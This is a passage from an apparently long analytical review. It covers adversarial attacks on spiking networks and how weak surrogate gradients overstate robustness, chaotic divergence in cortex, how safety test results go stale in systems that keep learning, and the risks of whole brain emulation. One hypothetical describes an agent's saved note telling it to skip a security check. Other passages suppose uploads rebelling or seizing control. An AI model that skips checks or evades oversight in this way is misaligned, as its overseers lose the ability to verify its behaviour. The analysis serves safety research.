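| None | 0 | 89.5% | 92.3% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 2/255 | 62.6% | 79.5% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 4/255 | 47.9% | 57.9% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 8/255 | 21.1% | 19.3% |
| No gradients, 500 tries | 8/255 | 52.3% | 61.1% |
| No gradients, 5,000 tries | 8/255 | 36.3% | 32.7% |

The spiking network did slightly better under the strongest attacks but clearly worse under the weaker ones. Schmolli and colleagues had given it extra adversarial training after the conversion, so its small lead may not come from the spikes. On a harder task with dense networks, the spiking and ordinary networks were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, at about 58 percent. Under gradient attacks of 2/255, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 39.6 percent and the spiking network's to 25.8 percent.

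### When a weak attack looks like a strong defence

A gradient attack can fail because the network is robust or because the gradient points in a useless direction, and the accuracy score looks the same in both cases. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) reported that the choice of surrogate gradient strongly affected whether attacks on spiking networks succeeded. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) found that attackers could do better by varying the surrogate gradient than by reusing the one from training. Yet in 2025, Schmolli and colleagues described reuse as still common and warned that it could give a false sense of security.

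Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, explain how the gradient gets lost. If g is the surrogate slope and u is the distance of a neuron's voltage from its threshold, they measure the loss as

G(u) = ∫ g(t) dt, from t = −|u| to |u|

The total area under g is 1, so when G is close to 1, almost all of the slope lies closer to the threshold than this neuron does. With the S-shaped surrogate and a steepness of 10, a neuron 0.3 from its threshold has a G of about 0.91 and passes back little information. Reducing the steepness to 2 lowers G to about 0.29, but the gradient then corresponds to a much smoother network than the real one.

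Wang and colleagues therefore adjust the steepness for every neuron, time step and image during the attack:

α = ω / (average |u|)

The constant ω sets the acceptable loss of signal. If ω is 2.67, a neuron that is usually 0.3 from its threshold gets a surrogate with a steepness of about 9, and one that is usually 0.05 away gets about 53. The surrogate is then as accurate as it can be without exceeding that loss. The full method combines this surrogate with an attack that adapts its step size.

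They tested this on spiking networks that had already been trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the attack's success rate rose from 75.4 percent with the surrogate used in training to 88.4 percent. For a network with a different neuron model, which has no fixed threshold or reset, it rose from 78.5 to 98.6 percent. An earlier attack designed for spiking networks had succeeded only about 44 percent of the time on that network, so an evaluator who relied on it would have thought the network resisted most attacks. Even the new figures may be too low, because the success rate was still rising slightly after 1,000 steps.

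The same problem weakens the defences. Developers usually run adversarial training with only 5 to 10 attack steps and the ordinary surrogate, so the network learns to resist weak attacks.

It also makes some promising results hard to interpret. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* describes a training method that reduces the number of neurons close to their thresholds by 40 percent. This could give real protection, since a small change is less likely to make a neuron fire if it is far from its threshold. But such neurons also have smaller surrogate gradients, which would weaken the attack even if the network were no more robust. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that one type of undefended spiking network matched several defended ones, and links this to its sparse gradients. Wang and colleagues'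 strongest results on CIFAR-10 came from networks of the same type, so sparse gradients are not good evidence of safety.

Attacks may at least cause detectable changes in a network's internal activity. In the image classifier from *Rare Events, Real Signals*, noise and adversarial changes to the images disrupted the usual relationship between a neuron and its ensemble, mainly in the early and middle layers. An operator might use this disruption to detect unfamiliar input, but the researchers tested only random noise and a one-step attack.

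### One extra spike

A brain-like system might be sensitive to accidental disturbances as well as those an attacker carefully chooses. This is mainly a concern in recurrent networks, where activity loops back to the same neurons. Cortical circuits probably operate in what *Encoding in Balanced Networks* calls a balanced state, in which each neuron receives strong excitation and strong inhibition that nearly cancel. Small fluctuations then determine when the neuron fires, so moving one spike can add, delay or remove others.

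In a chaotic network, the difference between two almost identical runs grows roughly as

d(t) = d₀ e^(λt)

until the runs are as different as two unrelated ones. Here d₀ is the initial difference, and λ is positive. Suppose the difference doubles every 5 milliseconds. One that starts at a millionth of its final size needs about 20 doublings, or 100 milliseconds, to reach it. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would add only 10 doublings, so it would extend an accurate forecast by just 50 milliseconds.

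London, Roth and colleagues (2010) looked for this amplification in the part of the rat cortex that processes touch from the whiskers (*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*). They estimated from recordings in living rats that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. Weak connections can produce this many, since a neuron with 1,400 targets would cause 28 extra spikes if each target had a 2 percent chance of firing one more. They calculated that this amplification makes neurons' voltages vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and that this variation carries no information.

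In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) simulated a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and random failures at its synapses, which let them repeat a run exactly. When they restarted the simulation twice from the same state but with different random numbers, the voltages in the two runs reached half their final difference within 20 milliseconds. When they kept the random numbers the same and added a single spike, the activity still became completely different. A larger network wouldn't necessarily average this out. *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks* reports that balanced networks without outside input have the same pattern of growth rates for small differences at any size.

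This complicates the interpretability experiments that a digital brain would make possible. If a researcher silences one neuron and activity changes everywhere over the next second, the neuron may be important, or any small disturbance might have had the same effect. To tell which, the researcher would need to repeat the experiment many times and compare the results with the effects of equally small changes elsewhere.

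### What diverging spikes mean for behaviour

The rat's behaviour may still be predictable. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, which can stay almost the same when the timing of individual spikes changes. Averaging over many neurons reduces the variation further. If the rates of 100 neurons each vary independently by 10 spikes per second, their average varies by only 1 spike per second.

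Outside input can also make activity more reliable. When Nolte and colleagues gave their model realistic whisker signals, some neurons fired at nearly the same millisecond in every run, even though the network was still chaotic. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result in mice, whose touch responses in one layer of the cortex varied less than random firing would, and often as little as possible.

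Behavioural experiments suggest that an animal usually notices a disturbance only if it affects more than one neuron. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) trained mice to lick when light activated neurons in the whisker area. Activating about 14 neurons was enough for the mice to detect it, and performance levelled off at about 37. Activity in neighbouring neurons fell at the same time, which helped keep total activity balanced. However, *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating a single neuron had a weak but measurable effect on behaviour.

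Small disturbances matter most when a decision is nearly tied. Suppose a system acts when its evidence exceeds a limit, and random variation in the evidence has a standard deviation of 1. Noise reverses the decision about 2 percent of the time if the evidence averages 2 units above the limit, and about 46 percent of the time if it averages 0.1 units above. One reversed decision could lead to different experiences and, in a system that learns, to lasting differences.

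Transformers have a similar weakness. They usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a different word early in an answer can change the rest of it. So for both kinds of system, people would have to predict how often a behaviour occurs rather than exactly what happens in a given run, and this takes many tests. If 1,000 independent runs show no dangerous act, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, because at that rate there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none.

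### How long a safety test lasts

Even a large set of tests describes a system only as it was when tested. Dalgleish and colleagues found that as mice learned, they could detect the activation of smaller numbers of neurons, so a threshold measured early in training would soon have been too high. A brain-like system that kept learning after release would raise the same problem for every behaviour its developers had tested.

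The robot that chooses between fetching glasses and picking up a coin shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose it now receives a reward of 1 for handing over the glasses and 0.5 for the coin. After training, it values the room with the glasses at 0.9 and the room with the coin at 0.5, so it fetches the glasses in every test. After release, it enters the glasses room once when the person is already wearing the glasses, and gets no reward. The same learning rule as before halves the room's value to 0.45. The robot now prefers the coin, which still gives a reward of 0.5. If it always chooses the room with the higher value, it will never go back and discover that the person needs help again.

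Nothing in this example malfunctioned, and the reward function didn't change. A copy with learning switched off would have kept fetching the glasses. Developers could reduce the problem by making the robot learn more slowly or explore occasionally, but exploration would also make it do things it hadn't done in the tests.

Later learning can also damage earlier training through catastrophic forgetting. Artificial networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, because both depend on the same connections. A system trained to avoid a dangerous act might lose that restraint if a new task changes the connections it depends on, even if the system is never rewarded for the act. Animals have this problem much less, so a system that copied how they avoid it might retain its safety training better than an ordinary network that kept learning.

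The chance that a test result is out of date also grows with time and with the number of copies. If learning had a 1 percent chance each day of changing a tested behaviour, the result would have about a 50 percent chance of still holding after 69 days. At that rate, if 1,000 copies learned separately, about 10 would change on the first day. The real rate is unknown and would depend on what the copies experienced. Mineault and colleagues point out that even genetically identical twins can lead very different lives.

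But learning can also make a system safer in unfamiliar conditions. A system that learns might correct a mistake after the first failure, while a fixed one will repeat it until its developers update it. Developers would have to choose between letting a system adapt and keeping its test results valid. Many brain-like designs could avoid outdated test results by keeping their weights fixed, as the converted spiking language models do. Fixing the weights is less attractive for an emulation, because without plasticity it would no longer act as the original brain would.

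### Memory in transformers

A transformer's behaviour depends on both its weights and its context, the text it is currently processing, so its behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. An instruction or a false claim in the context can change what the model does for the rest of a conversation. Developers can't test every context, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens.

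Some transformer systems also save notes and read them in later sessions. An agent might record that a security check always fails and can be skipped. If it reads this note at the start of every task, it may behave differently for months even though its weights haven't changed. Testing the agent without any saved notes would miss this, much as testing a newly trained brain-like system would miss the effects of what it learns later.

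When a transformer keeps its memory in written notes, that memory is easier to separate from the rest of the system than memory formed through plasticity. People can read the notes and delete a suspicious one, although the model may respond to the notes in ways that readers don't expect. They can also restore the tested system by starting the same weights with the same context. In a system that learns through plasticity, one experience may change many connections, and later experiences may change them again. Restoring a saved state would undo useful corrections along with the harmful changes.

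## Whether copying a human brain copies trustworthy values

An emulation would start with the goals of the person it copied, so its designers wouldn't need to supply them through a reward function or training text. Supporters of emulation see this as its main safety advantage. Any two people are much more alike than either is to most of the minds that engineers could build, so a digital person should have recognisably human motives. Others could trust its judgement about as much as they trust anyone's.

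The argument depends on three claims: that a faithful copy keeps the person's values, that some people are trustworthy enough to hold great power, and that the copy stays trustworthy as its circumstances and abilities change. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

### Whether an upload would protect its original

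The online essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) calls emulation an existence proof for alignment. A person could scan their own brain and run the copy, or upload, at a higher speed, creating a more capable agent with the same goals. The essay expresses confidence that a typical upload would care at least a little about its original, and would protect that person's life and try to improve it if it gained control of the world. It also considers near-perfect alignment possible, even with an upload that serves only the original's wishes, but predicts that this would work for some people and not others.

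The evidence is mostly introspection. The author cares about future versions of themselves whatever they are made of, and expects both copies to want to prevent human extinction and protect the same family and friends. This is reasonable evidence about the author but weak evidence about a typical person. The author also concedes that an upload might rebel if its original forced it to work constantly for nothing, and that torture could turn almost any upload against its original.

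Copying also creates a problem for goals that refer to the person who has them. The author wants to spend thousands of years solving mathematical problems, and wouldn't be satisfied if someone else solved them. After a scan, two people would have that wish, and the upload's success would only partly satisfy the original. The original and the upload could also conflict, for instance if both wanted to live with the same family.

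Scanning a brain in enough detail currently destroys it, so there might be no original left to protect. Everyone else would care about how the upload treats them. The essay doesn't claim that it would treat them well, because its author believes only in aligning an AI with one person, not with "human values" in general. An upload that loyally protected a dictator would be consistent with both of the author's claims.

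### How small errors could change a person

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a sceptical memo, separates a neuron's moment-to-moment responses from the way its connections change over hours and days, known as plasticity. Researchers understand the responses fairly well, and thought seems to survive a good deal of damage to the brain, since patients who lose large amounts of tissue can still think and speak. Researchers know much less about the rules of plasticity, and small chemical changes can disrupt it. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and some sedatives and lack of sleep impair memory formation. The memo therefore predicts that an emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules would resemble someone who has taken a drug for a long time. Friends would still recognise the person, but their learning, emotional control and personality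 would have changed.

A simple learning rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a person keeps an estimate V of how likely a stranger is to be helpful, and updates it after each encounter:

V ← V + α (outcome − V)

The outcome is 1 if the stranger helps and 0 otherwise, and α sets the speed of learning. If 80 percent of strangers help and α is 0.1, V settles at around 0.8. Now suppose that the emulation learns twice as fast from disappointments, with an α of 0.2 whenever a stranger doesn't help. Its estimate settles where the average gain equals the average loss:

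0.8 × 0.1 × (1 − V) = 0.2 × 0.2 × V

This gives a V of about 0.67. The emulation has the person's memories and meets the same kinds of stranger, but it comes to trust them less. Because the scan copied the old estimate of 0.8, a test on the first day would not detect the error. After 20 encounters, the estimate would have fallen to about 0.68 on average. Random errors in a copy may partly cancel out, but this error pushes the estimate in the same direction every time.

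Developers could avoid the problem by freezing the connections, as most simulations do now, but according to the memo, a frozen emulation would probably behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes other ways a copy could go wrong. Linssen and Koene work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which focuses on moving minds to new hardware, and they assume that emulation will eventually succeed. If software misses synapses in the scan, the emulation might lose or distort some of the person's memories. If the simulation's time steps are too long, its neurons can fire together when they shouldn't. Errors too small to matter alone might also add up, much as hundreds of genetic variants with tiny individual effects together influence intelligence.

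Linssen and Koene recommend comparing the emulation with the original on a wide range of tests, including planning, social understanding and personal memories. The emulation should match the original's results even where they are poor, so the copy of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic. But researchers haven't agreed on a set of tests, and an emulation that passed them all could still be unfaithful. Losing a biological body might also change someone's personality, needs and goals, even if the copy were perfect. To separate this effect from copying errors, Linssen and Koene suggest testing the emulation immediately after the upload, but an error in the emulation's learning rules would be hardest to detect then.

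Most people who take antidepressants or sleep badly don't become dangerous, so a small error might well make an emulation unhappy or unreliable without making it malicious. But wrong plasticity rules could also push an emulation into states that no biological brain can enter, where experience with drugs and illness would be a poor guide. According to the memo, it is quite possible that an uploaded person would be "effectively drunk or insane".

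### Partial copies and imitations

Even if a faithful copy kept a person's values, a cruder system might not. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* distinguishes partial brain emulations from whole ones, which behave as a human would over long periods. A partial emulation might reproduce the cortex but leave out the innate drives that helped form the person's values. It could keep much of the person's knowledge, but there would be little reason to expect it to keep their kindness.

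Developers might also approximate a person without scanning the whole brain. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes training a network to predict what a person will do next, using recordings from the person's brain to make prediction much easier. Over time, developers would give the network older and older recordings, so that it couldn't just detect a decision the person had already made. They would start with an untrained network instead of a large existing model so that, if the method failed, the result probably wouldn't begin much smarter than the person.

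Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has compared such a network to an alien actress who has to be smarter than the person she is imitating. A system can behave like someone by producing one plausible choice at a time, but to predict that person it needs to know how likely each choice is. If the person chooses tea 70 percent of the time, one simulation run gives only a single choice, and estimating the 70 percent with a typical error of 5 percentage points takes about 84 runs. Training for accurate prediction might therefore favour a more capable process inside the network, possibly with aims of its own.

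The essay accepts this argument but says developers can make the task easier. If the network's information fully determined the person's next action, a single run would be enough to predict it, and brain recordings would bring the network closer to that point. But people also react to outside events. According to a note added to the essay, the biggest obstacle is setting up the training so that the network never has to predict the outside world as well.

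An imitation might also be accurate for only a short time. According to the memo, developers could probably train a network that needs less computing power to reproduce an emulation's behaviour over the next few seconds, but it is much less certain that the network could reproduce how someone's beliefs develop over months or years. People would need to know whether it could before giving it lasting power.

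### Trusting a person with great power

A perfect copy of a dangerous person would be a dangerous AI. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, a computer scientist, says one of the main risks of emulation is that people with sociopathic or other dangerous traits could use it to gain power.

Developers could try to copy someone exceptionally good. Mineault and colleagues consider copying a mind like Gandhi's, but warn that this raises difficult questions about identity and values. They would prefer to copy selected human abilities, such as robust perception, cooperation and understanding what others think. This could leave out some human faults, but it would also give up the main attraction of copying a person. Nobody has ever met a mind with only the selected traits, so its designers would have no record of its behavior to rely on.

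In the comments on the uploading essay, published as *A world of competing human emulations*, one reader wrote that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and another worried that "power corrupts". Both were making general observations and cited no studies. Many rulers have behaved terribly, but people who seek power may have been different from the start, so their conduct doesn't show what power would do to someone chosen for good character. Some leaders have also shown restraint, such as George Washington, who stepped down after two terms as US president.

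But past rulers may have faced more limits than an emulation would. They depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and on populations that could revolt. Eckersley points out that even a billionaire who leads badly will probably fail to build a successful organisation. An emulation could fill an organisation with copies of itself that shared its aims, so 1,000 times the resources might give it 1,000 times the capacity.

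The essay suggests uploading more than ten people at first, once the technology has been well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If a few turned out to be dangerous, the rest could band together against them, as people do now. But a larger group is more likely to include someone dangerous. If 1 in 100 people who passed the screening were dangerous, a group of 10 would have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one, and a group of 100 about a 63 percent chance. This plan would therefore work only if no member could make enough copies to overpower the others.

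A commenter notes that screening people for skill in philosophy would probably produce a group with far more atheists than the general population, and that many people would object. If scanning still destroyed the brain, the first volunteers would also have to be unusually willing to take risks or already close to death.

### Speed, isolation and drift

People develop their characters at human speed and in the company of others, but an emulation might run at a different speed and alone. The uploading essay gives 10,000 times human speed as an example of a condition that could drive an upload insane. At that speed, if the human original took ten seconds to answer a question from the upload, the wait would feel to the upload like about 28 hours.

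Early emulations would probably be much slower, with a maximum of about five times human speed by the memo's estimate. At that speed, a ten-second pause would feel like 50 seconds. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also expect slower processors to make the technology's effects more gradual. Running several emulations together might prevent loneliness, but the group could still develop new norms before anyone outside noticed.

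Values can drift even in a mind running at ordinary speed. A commenter on the essay doubts that they have the same values as ten years ago, and expects a faster copy to diverge sooner. The author replies that people usually approve of how their values have changed. The commenter considers this close to a tautology, because people judge the change by their current values. Asking the earlier self would be a fairer test, and emulations might make this possible, since operators could save a copy before the emulation started work, restore it years later, and ask whether it approved of how the working emulation had changed. The essay's author expects that without some countermeasure of this kind, even a well-aligned upload would drift until it cared only a little about its original, or possibly less.

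An emulation's circumstances would also depend on who controlled the computer. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if computer owners can protect their processing time, but more likely to destabilise world politics if others can easily steal it. Linssen and Koene imagine a virus that tortures an emulation until someone pays a ransom. Attackers could also torture an emulation to make it work for them, and having a good character would do little to protect it.

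### Copying and selection

Copying could help keep values stable. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) proposes that operators save a person's state and study copies of it through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Once they understood the copies' loyalties, they could start a fresh copy for each task and delete it before its experiences changed its values. Errors in the emulation's plasticity rules would also have little time to build up.

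This works best for short tasks. A copy that needed a month to understand a problem would have to live through that month. Operators would then need to save a new state to keep what it had learned, and that state would include any drift from that month.

It would also require people willing to let others delete them. Shulman thinks some would accept deletion because they expected to survive as another copy, or for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person would die. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

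He expects superorganisms to outcompete other emulations because they could start every task with a rested copy and delete unsuccessful experiments. If emulations could multiply freely, their wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of computing, and less productive emulations could no longer afford to run. If one superorganism started as 1 percent of all emulations and its size relative to the rest grew by 10 percent a week, that ratio would grow about 142-fold (1.1⁵²) in 52 weeks, and the superorganism would make up about 59 percent of the population.

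Even if every copy kept its original's values, competition could replace the people whom developers had chosen for their character with people who were merely productive. Eckersley is concerned that selection might favour aggression, constant work or a desire to make as many copies as possible. Shulman also suggests that superorganisms would be more willing to fight wars. Ordinary people would see a victory that killed 90 percent of them as a disaster, whereas a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies. He sees possible benefits too, because officials with identical, stable values could reliably enforce a treaty or a democratic constitution, though they could enforce a permanent dictatorship just as reliably.

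### Enhancement

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon calls emulation "not a stable resting point". Once emulations existed, people would have strong reasons to modify them. Shulman expects most experimental changes to cause impairment or mental illness, but a few might increase productivity. If the market were competitive enough, groups might have to adopt those changes even if they also risked causing insanity or altering values.

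One commenter on the uploading essay imagines a company that uses only human uploads and a rival that builds minds with a working memory of a million items instead of about seven. The essayist replies that regulators could ban reckless modifications, or that emulations might find ways to improve themselves without losing their values. Both replies depend on limiting competition long enough to find a safe way to improve emulations.

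Some improvements wouldn't change the mind itself. In the essay's example, an emulation writes software tools and understands why they work. But the essay argues that tools alone probably couldn't close most of the gap with AI systems that don't have to preserve a human mind. Bigger gains would probably require changes to the emulated brain. Small chemical changes can already alter someone's personality, and according to the memo, a large increase in intelligence would probably be a much greater intervention. Its effects might also be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI whose architecture the developers control.

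### Whether a language model would be easier to trust

The memo also questions whether a human emulation would be more trustworthy than a language model. Developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model, and by the time emulation is possible they will have put much more effort into designing, aligning and testing language models. Even a perfect emulation might not remain trustworthy in such unusual circumstances.

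The claim about visibility is true of living people but not necessarily of emulations, whose operators could read every simulated neuron. The argument about testing is stronger. Developers can run the same language model through millions of situations, including ones where it could do harm, whereas a person has lived only one life, and few people have ever held great power. Shulman's staged tests could reduce this disadvantage if it were ethical to run them on an emulation.

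People do have long experience of human motives, though, which Mineault and colleagues count as an advantage of building systems with human-like intelligence. An employer who checks a reference relies on ambition, loyalty and resentment working in much the same way in most people. A language model can describe these motives without having them, so its good behaviour in one situation may be weaker evidence of how it will behave in another.

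But this experience comes from people who live at one speed and can't copy themselves. It would be a reasonable guide to an unmodified emulation running at about human speed, but not to a thousand enhanced copies. Familiarity could even make people careless. If a flawed upload still had a trusted friend's voice, jokes and memories, people who knew the friend might test it less thoroughly than they would a new language model.

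## Whether research on emulation makes the route to advanced AI safer

Even if emulations turned out to be trustworthy, the research could do harm before anyone finished one, because it would produce knowledge about the brain that AI developers could use straight away. The case for supporting the research therefore depends on what people would learn along the way and whether emulations would arrive in time to help.

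### Emulation as a platform for safer AI

Salamon doesn't treat emulation as a substitute for AGI. Emulated researchers could design an AGI faster than biological ones, so a world with emulations would eventually build AGI or find a lasting way to stop. The present world is temporary in the same way. Either world could end in a controlled transition to far more capable AI, an uncontrolled one, totalitarianism or extinction. Salamon asks whether developing emulation first improves the odds of a good outcome.

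Her answer is "probably", mainly because emulations could give the leading developer time for safety work that an arms race would tempt it to skip. Suppose one developer has a four-year lead, as she says the United States had in building the atomic bomb. If that developer's emulations think 1,000 times faster than people, they can do 4,000 years of thinking before the runner-up catches up.

Emulations would also find it easier to keep up with the AI programs they were testing, because a computer twice as fast would run both the experimental AI and the emulation studying it twice as fast. Because emulations would be more or less like people, society could prepare safeguards for them in advance.

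Salamon was least certain whether emulation could come first. Emulation needs faster computers, better brain imaging, and enough computational neuroscience to turn the images into a working model. Progress on any of these would also speed up brain-like AI.

### Bostrom's and Eth's comparisons of the routes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers brain-like AGI less safe than either emulation or AI designed from scratch. He calls it neuromorphic AI, although it doesn't need neuromorphic hardware. Its developers would have borrowed parts of the brain's design without fully understanding them, making it messier than an AI designed from scratch and so harder to give a chosen goal. It would also lack the compassion that an emulation would copy from a person. Bostrom worries that promoting emulation could lead to this kind of AI first, because partial knowledge of the brain might be enough to build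 it.

Some invented numbers show how this could reverse Salamon's conclusion. Suppose that AI designed from scratch carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. With emulation first, the arrival of emulations carries a 10 percent risk, and the later step to AGI carries 15 percent because the emulations have had time to prepare. The total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 percent, so emulation is the safer route. But now suppose that a push for emulation has a probability p of producing brain-like AGI first, with a 50 percent risk. The overall risk becomes

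0.5p + 0.235(1 − p)

which exceeds 30 percent once p is above about 0.25. The push would backfire if it led to brain-like AGI more than about one time in four.

Daniel Eth compared the same three routes in 2017 and concluded that getting emulation first would be better than getting AI designed from scratch first. Eth also expected a second transition to a less constrained and more powerful AGI, but thought that emulations would handle it more safely than biological humans would, partly because emulations would be more intelligent and think faster.

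To avoid Bostrom's problem, Eth looked for a technology that would favour emulation over brain-like AGI, and proposed nanoscale neural probes, which would monitor neurons and their chemical signals from inside a living brain. Much of the brain's processing happens within cells, so Eth thought an emulation would probably be impossible without such probes.

However, a technology can be essential for emulation and still do more to advance brain-like AGI than emulation. Probes that tracked every signal in a piece of cortex would also help researchers work out how the cortex learns. Eth saw a similar danger in a commenter's suggestion to upload people gradually through an artificial extension of the cortex. Eth replied that without a detailed understanding of the brain, the result might be closer to neuromorphic AGI than to the original person.

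Current plans for a human emulation also don't need Eth's probes, because they start by slicing and imaging a dead brain. But this method can't record neurons in a living brain, which Eth's probes would have done. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

### Why a half-finished emulation could be dangerous

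The essay that distinguishes partial brain emulations from whole ones extends Bostrom's worry into a general argument that emulation research does harm by default. Its author accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that researchers will master some parts of the brain long before others. At some point they will be able to reproduce something that makes human brains powerful, but not a whole person. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron might be enough. AI companies could then copy that component many times and train the result for their own purposes. The author estimates that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problems would be quite bad, and that only solving nearly all of them would be good.

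Filling the gaps with machine learning would make this worse. A team that can model how neurons respond from moment to moment, but not how their connections change, could train an artificial learning rule to supply the missing part. But performance is much easier to measure than whether the system learns as a particular person would, so the training would mostly favour performance. The resulting system might act like that person for 30 seconds and then gradually become a capable but inhuman mind.

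A project could try to keep its discoveries secret until it finished, but the essay's author doubts that such a large, long effort could avoid leaks. Copying the brain without trying to understand it wouldn't solve the problem either, since tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex.

One commenter objected that AI companies are advancing quickly without any help from brain research. The author replied that the plan only makes sense if an emulation can do something important that existing AI can't. That ability would have to exist in a computer before the emulation was complete, and other developers could take it. This reply works well against people who value emulations for their intelligence, but less well against those who value them for their motives, because a trustworthy emulation could be useful without any ability that AI lacks.

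The historical record gives some reason to expect little spillover. The sceptical memo on emulation and the AI transition puts neuroscience's contribution to AI progress at about 3 percent, and a $100 million investment in emulation at about 7 percent of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience. The investment would therefore bring AGI forward by

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

But this is an average over a field that mostly isn't trying to reproduce the brain's algorithms. The essay's author thinks little has spilled over because neuroscience hasn't got very far, and that more would spill over from a project close to a human emulation. The author also notes that Flourish and Astera Neuro, each with around $500 million in funding, are already trying to find those algorithms. If either succeeded first, an emulation project would reveal less that wasn't already known, and the author concedes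 that the project might then be worth attempting.

### Byrnes's case for connectomics

Byrnes is enthusiastic about connectomics, but he partly agrees with this. He guesses that an unspecified emulation project would do more harm than good. He also expects that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it will already understand it well enough to build brain-like AGI.

He cares most about which part of the brain researchers understand first. He expects developers to leave out social drives that nobody understands, so he would like researchers to work out the steering subsystem long before the learning subsystem. At present, he says, nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning subsystem.

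Byrnes argues that connectomes would help correct this imbalance. In the cortex, a connectome mainly shows the connections an animal has ended up with, much like the weights of a trained network, and gives only indirect evidence of the learning rule that produced them. The cortex is also fairly uniform, so small samples show most of what a complete map would. The steering subsystem, by contrast, contains a few thousand distinctive groups of neurons, and by his estimate researchers carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would help researchers choose which groups to study, though it wouldn't show which ones produce compassion.

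He also thinks that knowledge of the steering subsystem is safer to publish than knowledge of how the cortex learns, which could speed up AGI a great deal. If an AGI can be capable without compassion, discovering how the brain produces compassion would do little to speed up AGI.

The essay's author is open to connectomics being an exception, but has several doubts. A whole-brain connectome would include the cortex, and publishing it could make partial emulations easier to build. Human cortex might also have useful, unexpected features that mouse cortex lacks. And funders have a poor record of telling safe research from dangerous research in advance.

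Neither of them wants a project to reveal how the cortex learns, but they disagree about how much a wiring diagram would show. The existing map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is a partial test. If it leads to better learning algorithms for AI, Byrnes's claim that larger maps are safe will look weaker.

They also disagree about how soon AGI will arrive and whether it can be delayed. The essay's author thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and that treaties and social pressure could delay it considerably, so even a small acceleration would be a real loss. Byrnes thinks the chance of such a long wait is under half, and doubts that anyone could stop basic AI research worldwide. But a short wait also weakens his own case. He suggests that a basic human connectome might be ready around 2040, or in 2050 or later if funding is poor, and researchers might then need years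 to make sense of it. If AGI arrived in the early 2030s, they would have to rely on maps of smaller brains.

### Scanning and functionalization

The memo divides the work of building an emulation into two parts. Scanning records the state of a particular brain, including which neurons connect and how strongly. Functionalization means working out the rules for how neurons respond to input and change over time.

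The difficulty in scanning a human brain is mostly its scale. By the memo's estimate, imaging one with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a gel until light microscopes can resolve the synapses, might reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion, assuming engineers can combine the speed of one existing system with the resolution of another. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, though compression could shrink the images by a factor of up to 128.

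Functionalization is harder to budget for, mainly because of the rules of plasticity. Detailed imaging destroys the tissue, so nobody can use it to watch the same synapse change over hours or days. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and preserving different samples at different times. Nobody knows how many such measurements would be enough, but a million might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 to $10 billion.

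*Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons that accompanies the State of Brain Emulation report, gives optimistic dates and budgets. A convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and the first human emulation might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Both estimates assume that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. Even then, the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later, between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

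Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. This is a problem for Salamon's plan, which relies on copying specific people whose values and abilities others already know. A generic emulation would have no life history by which to judge its character.

### What it would cost to run one

The memo estimates that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI. The main constraint is memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and at roughly 20 bytes each, their strengths, connections and learning states would fill about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the number of chips is

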